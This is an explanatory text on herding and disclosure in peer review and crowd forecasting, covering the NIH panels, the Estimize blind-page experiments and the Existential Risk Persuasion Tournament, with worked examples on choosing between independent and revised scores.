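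Part of the agreement within panels came from the rules. NIH expects members who were not assigned an application to score within the range that its three reviewers announce, and to say so if they don't. Pier and colleagues also recorded how panels negotiated what the numbers meant. Two panels gave the same application a preliminary average of 3.0. In one panel, all three reviewers later announced a 4, then changed to 5 after the chair remarked that their concerns were serious for such a good score. That panel's final score was 50 on a scale from 10 (best) to 90, and the other panel's was 30.

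The experiment is weaker evidence that discussion destroys agreement between panels. The fall from 0.231 to −0.052 is only apparent, because the first figure covers all the applications and the second covers only the better half. Among the discussed applications, the panels agreed no better than chance even before discussion. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages did grow, from 0.71 to 1.31 points. But each panel discussed only applications it had given good preliminary scores, which kept the first averages artificially close. It is safer to conclude that discussion produced a lot of agreement within panels and none between them.

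Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which discussion also did not improve reliability. Fogelholm and colleagues randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 applications. In other settings, discussion may change little. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

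### How often separate processes choose the same proposals

In 2024 the Volkswagen Foundation put 140 proposals through two selection processes. In one, applicants individually scored one another's proposals. In the other, staff drew up a shortlist, reviewers scored it and a panel discussed the best proposals. *Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first process selected ten proposals and the second selected eleven, with only three in common.

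Both processes made the same decision on 125 of the 140 proposals, or 89%, which is close to the 86% expected if they had picked ten and eleven proposals at random, because both reject almost everything. Agreement can exceed chance by more than this. Two panels for Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council independently considered the same 60 early-career applications and made the same decision on 83%, compared with about 57% expected by chance. The two German processes differed in more than their reviewers, so their disagreement doesn't measure the reliability of either one.

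### Reviewers who see scores without a discussion

In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested the effect of seeing only other reviewers' scores by having 277 medical-school faculty members review 47 research proposals online. After scoring on their own, reviewers in the treatment group saw a range of scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented the range and placed it at random above or below the reviewer's own score, except at the ends of the scale. Reviewers in the treatment group changed 47% of their scores, usually by one point. Those in the control group, who saw no other scores, changed none of their 30 scores.

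All but one of the changed scores moved toward the invented ones. Because those invented scores contained no information about the proposal, a panel that had all seen the same invented range would have agreed more without learning anything. The changes were small, but if the organisers had used the revised scores, only two of the six winners would still have won.

Seeing other people's comments seems to change judgments less than seeing their scores does, although the evidence comes from a different field. Reviewers for ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, each rank ten proposals for telescope time, and may then read other reviewers' comments but not their ranks. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) reports that reviewers changed only 6.5% of ranks afterwards. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) reports that in the system's first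 year, 842 reviewers chose to enter this second stage and 351 of them changed a rank or a comment. The final ranks are therefore nearly independent, and they vary widely. About 26% of proposals received both the best possible rank and the worst. This spread shows how much individual reviewers differ more accurately than a panel's consensus would.

### What to report

An organiser should report the reliability of the independent scores, both for one rater and for the mean, along with the number of raters and how much the items' average scores vary. Their reliability can't include agreement created by disclosure, because raters give these scores before it.

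Agreement between panels that never met is the useful measure of the revised scores' reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues call replicate panels the most direct test of a panel's reliability, but note that they are usually too expensive. Sending a random sample of items to a second panel costs less, though a small sample gives a wide interval. If that is impossible too, the organiser should report agreement among the independent scores and not replace it with agreement within the panel after revision.

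Separate panels can still share a bias. In the experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues, reviewers lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. If every panel does this, they will all mark down proposals that divide opinion, and their agreement will look like reliability. Detecting such a bias requires data on outcomes, which the next section covers.

Any interval around a crowd estimate should allow for correlated errors. Suppose 20 forecasters' errors each have a standard deviation of 30 cents, and any two errors have a correlation of 0.3. Their scores will differ from one another with a standard deviation of about 25 cents, because the shared part of the error shifts every score equally. Dividing 25 by the square root of 20 gives a standard error of 5.6 cents. But with this correlation, the 20 forecasters are equivalent to 2.985 independent ones,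 so the correct standard error is 30 divided by the square root of 2.985, or 17.4 cents. This makes the interval about three times as wide. The analyst can estimate the correlation from earlier questions with known answers.

When participants have influenced one another in groups, the analyst should again count groups, not people. Suppose four separate panels of five produce means of 92, 97, 110 and 121 cents. The overall mean is 105 cents, and the standard error, based on four observations, is 6.5 cents. With so few panels, the 95% interval runs from about 84 to 126 cents. An analyst who resamples instead should draw whole panels. Butters and colleagues could resample individual reviews because their applicants never saw one another's scores. On average, 5.5 of the ten proposals originally selected using the applicants' scores were selected again when the reviews were resampled.

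### Reliability of recovered private scores

A reliability figure for recovered scores depends on both the raters and the correction. For the five reviewers who moved 40% of the way to their panel's mean, the true k is 0.6. An analyst who had only their revised scores would recover the private ones using an assumed k.

| Assumed k | Calculated reliability of the mean |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 (true) | 0.68 |
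| 0.8 | 0.82 |
| 1 (no correction) | 0.89 |

All four rows describe the same panels with the same averages. An analyst who chose the k that made the recovered scores most consistent would apply no correction. Reporting the reliability for every plausible k is better because it shows readers how much of the reliability comes from the assumed k.

Some corrections also make scores more consistent by themselves. A model that pulls uncertain private scores toward the item's average raises reliability in the same way disclosure does, by moving the scores closer together. Deleting outliers has a similar effect. In the Volkswagen trial, differences between proposals accounted for 8.9% of the variance in applicants' scores, and for 19.1% after the foundation dropped the highest and lowest score for each proposal. If reviewers' disagreements follow a bell curve, deleting two scores in ten would by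 itself raise 8.9% to about 20%. The Spearman-Brown formula would then put the reliability of the average at about 0.65 instead of 0.49, although a new set of reviewers would agree with the average no better than before.

An analyst can find out how much consistency a correction creates by applying it to simulated scores with no true differences between items. The reliability should be close to zero. Trimming fails this test because dropping the highest and lowest of ten random scores per item produces a reliability of nearly 0.4 for the mean of the other eight.

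For a stronger check, the analyst can use people whose independent scores the organiser saved. The analyst hides those scores, recovers them from the revised ones and compares the recovered scores with the saved ones. If the recovered scores agree with one another much more than the saved ones do, the extra agreement came from the model.

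## Test accuracy and choose which score to report

Consistent scores can all be wrong, so an analyst needs known outcomes to tell whether the independent or the revised scores were more accurate. Estimize is good for this comparison because every company eventually publishes the figure that Estimize users were forecasting.

### What the Estimize records show

Da and Huang began with the site's records from March 2012 to March 2015. These cover 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 quarterly earnings announcements, or releases, each with at least ten forecasts. Because the site logged page visits, they could tell which users had spent more than five seconds on the page showing other people's forecasts before entering their own. In a typical release, about 36% of forecasts came from users who had done so.

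On the same release, individual forecasts by users who had looked were about 0.7 cents more accurate than those by users who hadn't. But when Da and Huang averaged each group's forecasts for each release, the average of the users who hadn't looked was closer to the reported earnings 59% of the time.

Group size alone may explain some of that 59%. A typical release had 20 forecasts, so the comparison is between an average of about 13 forecasts and an average of about 7. If all the errors were independent, the larger group's average would be more accurate about 60% of the time even if nobody influenced anybody. If half the variance of each person's error were shared with everyone else, it would be more accurate about 52% of the time.

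Consensus errors were also larger on releases where more users looked at other forecasts. By Da and Huang's regression, a release in which everyone looked would have a consensus error 3.8 cents larger than one in which nobody did, a big difference given that the median error was only 3 cents. But when they measured the consensus error relative to Wall Street's error on the same release, the difference shrank to about 0.8 cents. Much of the 3.8 cents may therefore arise because users look more often when earnings are hard to predict.

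### Random assignment to a blind page

In the second and third quarters of 2015, Da and Huang worked with Estimize on experiments that avoid these problems. The site chose companies at random and showed a blind page to a random selection of the users who came to forecast them. A pop-up message explained that the site would hide other users' forecasts until the user entered one, then restore the full page and let the user revise it.

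Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with a *default forecast*, the one closest to it in time from a different user who could see the full page. They dropped pairs whose forecasts were more than 24 hours apart and releases with fewer than 15 pairs. This left 103 releases, 13 from a pilot and 90 from a second round. Pairing ensured that the blind and default consensuses averaged the same number of forecasts.

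Users could leave the blind page without forecasting, which would have given the blind consensus an unfair advantage if only the well-informed had stayed. But blind users were more likely to enter a forecast than users who saw the full default page. The two groups of forecasters also had similar records, with average past errors of 11.1 cents for the blind group and 11.5 cents for the default group. In each group, 27% were professional analysts.

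Individual default forecasts were slightly more accurate than the blind ones, by about 0.2 cents on average, and their standard deviation was 11% lower. Yet the blind consensus was more accurate than the default consensus in 62 of the 103 releases.

In the pilot, Da and Huang also compared the same users' forecasts before and after the site restored the page. They carried over the blind forecast of anyone who chose not to revise, so both consensuses included everyone. The blind consensus was more accurate than the revised one in 10 of the 13 releases, less accurate in two and equally accurate in one. However, the individual blind forecasts had a larger average squared error than the revised ones in 10 of the 13 releases.

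### Why individuals improved and the crowd didn't

Both results are consistent with the error identity, in which the crowd's squared error equals the average squared individual error minus diversity. Suppose our five forecasters enter their independent scores on a blind page. The site then shows them a consensus of 112 cents, based on earlier users, and each forecaster moves halfway to it. The company later reports 100 cents.

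| | Blind | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 70, 85, 100, 120, 150 | 91, 98.5, 106, 116, 131 |
| Mean | 105 | 108.5 |
| Average squared individual error | 805 | 267 |
| Diversity | 780 | 195 |
| Squared error of the mean | 25 | 72 |

Four of the five forecasters end up closer to the truth. The average squared individual error falls by 538, but diversity falls by 585, so the crowd's squared error rises by 47.

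The mean got worse here because the displayed consensus was further from the truth than the blind forecasters' mean. If the site had displayed 95, the same behaviour would have moved the mean from 105 to exactly 100. The experiments therefore suggest that the consensus users saw was often a poor guide to which way the blind consensus should move.

Early errors are one likely reason. In the records from before the experiments, a bias in the early forecasts was more likely to persist into the last five days before an announcement when more of the late forecasters had looked at the page. Some users also had far more influence than others, which Da and Huang measured with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, by treating one user's visit to another's forecasts as a link. Users put more weight on the consensus when many influential users had already forecast. If influential users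 raised the consensus on a day when the company's shares did badly, the final consensus tended to be less accurate.

### How strong is the evidence?

Da and Huang give a one-sided p-value below 0.0001 for the 62 wins in 103 releases. But a plain sign test, which treats each release as a coin toss between two equally good consensuses, gives a p-value of about 0.02. A value below 0.0001 would take about 71 wins. The observed win rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from roughly 50% to 70%.

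Even 0.02 may be too low, because the sign test assumes that the releases are independent. They all fall within a few months, so an economic surprise could have pushed many companies' earnings in the same direction, and the same users may have forecast several companies.

For the pilot, a sign test on 10 wins out of 12, leaving out the tie, also gives a p-value of about 0.02. But the 103 releases include the pilot's, so the two results aren't independent. The sizes of the wins are also a reason for caution. The table gives the error of each consensus in cents, calculated from Da and Huang's published figures for each company.

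| Company | Forecasters | Blind error | Revised error | Advantage of blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 17 | 166.82 | 168.12 | 1.30 |
| Ford | 24 | 3.42 | 3.92 | 0.50 |
| Bank of America | 16 | 2.63 | 3.06 | 0.43 |
| Exxon Mobil | 19 | 31.95 | 32.32 | 0.37 |
| FireEye | 16 | 3.44 | 3.69 | 0.25 |
| Johnson & Johnson | 17 | 3.18 | 3.29 | 0.11 |
| Whole Foods | 20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
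| Facebook | 91 | 2.27 | 2.36 | 0.09 |
| Under Armour | 40 | 1.70 | 1.73 | 0.03 |
| Apple | 133 | 7.44 | 7.45 | 0.01 |
| Alcoa | 22 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Chipotle | 35 | 21.14 | 20.86 | −0.28 |
| Gilead | 58 | 53.41 | 50.47 | −2.94 |
| **Average** | | **22.94** | **22.94** | **0.00** |

Half of the blind consensus's ten wins are by about a tenth of a cent or less, and its loss on Gilead cancels nearly all the gain from its wins. The average error is the same in both phases, but with only 13 releases, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to 0.6 cents. Averaging squared errors instead puts the blind consensus about 0.5% ahead, mostly because of Goldman Sachs. The pilot therefore shows that the blind consensus was more accurate on most releases, but not that it reduced the average error.

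Da and Huang judged individual releases by *jackknife resampling*, which removes one user at a time and recalculates both consensuses. For Facebook, the experiment had 24 pairs, and the blind consensus was more accurate whichever pair they removed. By this test, the blind consensus was significantly more accurate in 58 of the 103 releases, and the default consensus in 38.

These 96 "significant" results show that a single user seldom determined which consensus was more accurate. But if Facebook had earned a few cents more or less, the other consensus might have been more accurate in all 24 resamples. To learn about future announcements, the analyst needs data from more announcements, not more resamples of the users who forecast this one.

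The experiments remain the best evidence on the question for a live forecasting site. They used random assignment and groups of equal size, and their result points in the same direction as the earlier records. Hiding the crowd's estimates probably made the Estimize consensus more accurate, though the improvement may be small.

### After the whole site went blind

The results persuaded Estimize, which in November 2015 began hiding other users' forecasts from everyone at first. "We were floored by the results," the company wrote on its blog, in a passage quoted by Washington University in St. Louis. In its announcement, the company told users that their own estimates might be less accurate than the average of their peers but would help build a better consensus.

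Da and Huang then checked how often the Estimize consensus was closer to reported earnings than the Wall Street consensus. They compared the same 1,641 companies, in the same quarter of the year, before March 2015 and after the switch. The Estimize consensus was closer 56.67% of the time before and 64.11% after. For releases with more than 30 estimates, the share rose from 62.4% to 66.7%, a difference that could more easily be chance (p = 0.09).

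The university's account describes these as the results with other forecasts visible and with them hidden, but they also come from two different periods, and no group of companies kept the old page through the second one. Comparing Estimize's accuracy with Wall Street's allows for earnings becoming easier or harder to predict in general, but not for Wall Street's forecasts getting worse or Estimize attracting better forecasters. Da and Huang did check that the improvement wasn't due to larger crowds. The length of the second period is also unclear, since their text gives its end as October 2016 and the note to their table gives February 2016. If Estimize had kept the old page for a random tenth of its companies, a direct comparison would have settled most of these doubts.

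The later Estimize consensus is not purely independent either. The site hides other forecasts only "initially", and elsewhere in the study Da and Huang calculate the consensus from each user's most recent forecast. If they did the same here, some of the forecasts behind the 64.11% were revised after users saw the crowd's forecasts. The figure therefore supports making everyone answer blind first, but not ignoring their later answers.

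### Score both phases on the same questions

A two-phase study allows a cleaner comparison than Estimize's before-and-after one. The analyst should use the same questions and people in both phases, and choose the mean or the median before seeing any outcomes. The analyst can then use four numbers for each question to address two separate issues.

| | Independent scores | Revised scores | Whose accuracy it measures |
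|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual error | Average of each person's error | The same, after disclosure | A typical participant's |
| Crowd error | Error of the mean or median | The same, after disclosure | The single published figure's |

The analyst should next subtract one crowd error from the other on each question and average the differences. The precision of the result depends on the number of questions, not the number of people. If the independent crowd estimate truly has the smaller error on 60% of questions, a study needs about 150 unrelated questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the rate is 55%, the study needs more than 600.

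Errors on questions with very different scales need a common scale before averaging. In the pilot, Goldman Sachs accounts for more than half of the total error, so a plain average mostly reflects Goldman Sachs. Da and Huang repeated their main accuracy analysis with each error divided by the company's share price. Dividing by the spread of the independent scores would also work, provided the analyst uses the same divisor for both phases. The analyst should report the number of wins alongside the average difference, because the two can give very different results, as they did in the pilot.

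Revised scores come later, so news or a second look may have improved them. The analyst should therefore subtract any improvement in the no-disclosure control groups from the improvement in the disclosure groups, for both crowd and individual errors. For the crowd error, the control groups need to be the same size as the disclosure groups.

### When a better estimate produces a worse vote

Many groups collect estimates to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company will beat the Wall Street consensus. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) points out that missing the consensus by a single cent can cause a sudden fall in a company's perceived value. The paper shows that sharing estimates can improve a group's average while making its majority vote less accurate.

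In their illustration, a team can buy a database for $100,000 or build one for an unknown cost that is in fact lower, so it should build. Before discussion, the team's average estimate of the building cost is $132,500, and 60% would vote to buy. Afterwards, the average falls to $120,000, which is closer to the truth, but 80% would vote to buy. The highest estimates fall but stay above $100,000, so those members still vote to buy. Two members whose estimates were below $100,000 move above it and now wrongly vote to buy as well.

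The same thing can happen in the earnings example. Suppose the Wall Street consensus is 101 cents and the company reports 100, so it doesn't beat the consensus. Three of the five independent scores (70, 85 and 100) are below 101, so the majority is right. The forecasters then see their mean of 105. The one at 150 moves 60% of the way to it, and the others move 40%. Their revised scores are 84, 93, 102, 114 and 123. The mean improves from 105 to 103.2, but the forecaster who was exactly right has moved from 100 to 102, so three of the five scores are now above 101 and the majority is wrong.

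When people share only their votes, Becker and colleagues expect the initial majority to grow in most cases, because people in the majority rarely have a reason to switch. The larger majority makes the decision look better supported, even when the decision is wrong. They found this pattern in a new dataset and three existing ones, and in many cases it persisted when people exchanged numerical estimates before voting.

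They advise keeping people independent when the group must vote, and letting them learn from one another when it can decide without voting. The advice on learning applies to groups whose members form their own opinions first and then take part equally. Estimize users did neither before the switch, which may be why sharing made their average less accurate. An organiser should also store the estimates behind the votes, because an analyst can work out the votes from them but not the reverse.

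Comparing the crowd's mean with the threshold doesn't always lead to the right decision. In the earnings example, the mean is above 101 before and after disclosure, so it gives the wrong answer both times, while the independent vote gives the right one. An analyst who scores past questions should therefore score the decision as well as the estimate.

### Questions that have no outcome yet

Some questions will stay open for decades. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, asked about catastrophes as far ahead as 2100. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first submitted their own forecasts, then discussed them in groups of experts or groups of superforecasters,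 where they saw arguments as well as numbers. The organisers later merged the two kinds of group for more debate and another round of forecasts.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, and that few people changed their minds during the discussions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise found that four months of discussion did not materially move either side.

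These results support the claim that persuasion in this format didn't bring the two sides together. They don't show which side was right, or whether the first forecasts were better than the last. The lack of movement also doesn't prove that people considered the arguments and rejected them. In comments on the announcement, one reader gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and a participant recalls that feedback often took more than a week to arrive.

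A smaller follow-up makes poor engagement a less likely explanation, at least for disagreements about artificial intelligence. Some of its 22 participants put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and others at about 0.1%. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, says that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each and mostly understood one another's arguments, yet hardly converged. The organisers also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might settle the dispute. The best of these would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

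When outcomes are not available, an organiser needs another way to reward careful answers. For dates after 2030, the tournament used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will forecast. Hadshar, in a post written with the Institute, cites evidence that people who do this well also make better short-range forecasts, but says it is unclear whether that extends to long-range ones. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small community who often discuss forecasts with one another.

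Agreement with the crowd would be an especially bad substitute for accuracy in a two-phase study. If everyone moves 40% of the way to the mean after disclosure, agreement rises whether or not the scores become more accurate. Revised scores would look better than the private ones even if disclosure had moved the whole crowd in the wrong direction. Reciprocal scoring is less vulnerable because participants predict others' forecasts separately from making their own, but those predictions also become easier once participants have seen the forecasts.

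An analyst can still work out which results would favor each score. If the independent mean is 105 cents and the revised mean is 109.5, the revised mean will be closer if the company earns more than 107.25 cents, the midpoint. If a crowd lowers its probability estimate from 6% to 3%, the revised estimate has the better expected Brier score when the true probability is below 4.5%. A single event can't show whether it is, because if the event doesn't happen, 3% will score better than 6% even if the true probability was 6%.

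Results on earlier questions can help if those questions resemble the open ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by September 2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The median forecast was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast, which is good evidence for combining forecasts. Individually, the forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

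Combining forecasts didn't remove the error that forecasters shared. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

These comparisons are between groups of people and between individual and combined forecasts, not between forecasts made before and after discussion, so an organiser can't use them to choose which phase to report. They also don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust, because people's accuracy on the 38 questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk. The next large set of answers is due in 2030. Until then, the tournament's results show what two informed groups believed and that discussion barely changed it, but not whether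 either group's estimates of extinction risk are accurate.

### Which score to report

If readers need a single figure and nobody has tested both phases on similar questions, the organiser should report the independent crowd estimate. The Estimize experiments give some support to this choice, and an independent estimate can't contain errors that participants picked up from one another's scores. But the evidence isn't strong enough to outweigh a good track record, so if the revised crowd estimate has had smaller errors over many similar questions, the organiser should report that instead.

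| Purpose | Score to report |
|---|---|
| Publish one crowd figure, with no track record | Independent mean or median |
| Publish one crowd figure, after revised scores have done better on similar questions | Revised mean or median, with the independent one beside it |
| Give each participant a figure to act on | That person's revised score, if revising has reduced individual errors on similar questions |
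| Decide by majority vote | Independent votes |
| Show how much people disagree | Spread of the independent scores |
| Use what people learned from discussion | Revised scores averaged across separate groups, with the independent average beside them |
| Measure herding | Both scores for every person, and the control group's |
| Inform a decision before the outcome is known | Both crowd estimates, with their dates and what participants saw between them |

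The choice between the two crowd estimates matters mainly when they would lead to different decisions. Readers then need to know that the answer depends on whether participants had seen one another's scores, and reporting both estimates takes one extra line.

The organiser should choose the main figure before learning the outcome. Someone who picked the more accurate phase for each company afterwards in the Estimize pilot would report an average error of 22.7 cents, although both phases averaged 22.9. The difference is small because the two consensuses were close, but it grows as the consensuses move apart, even if neither phase is more accurate overall.
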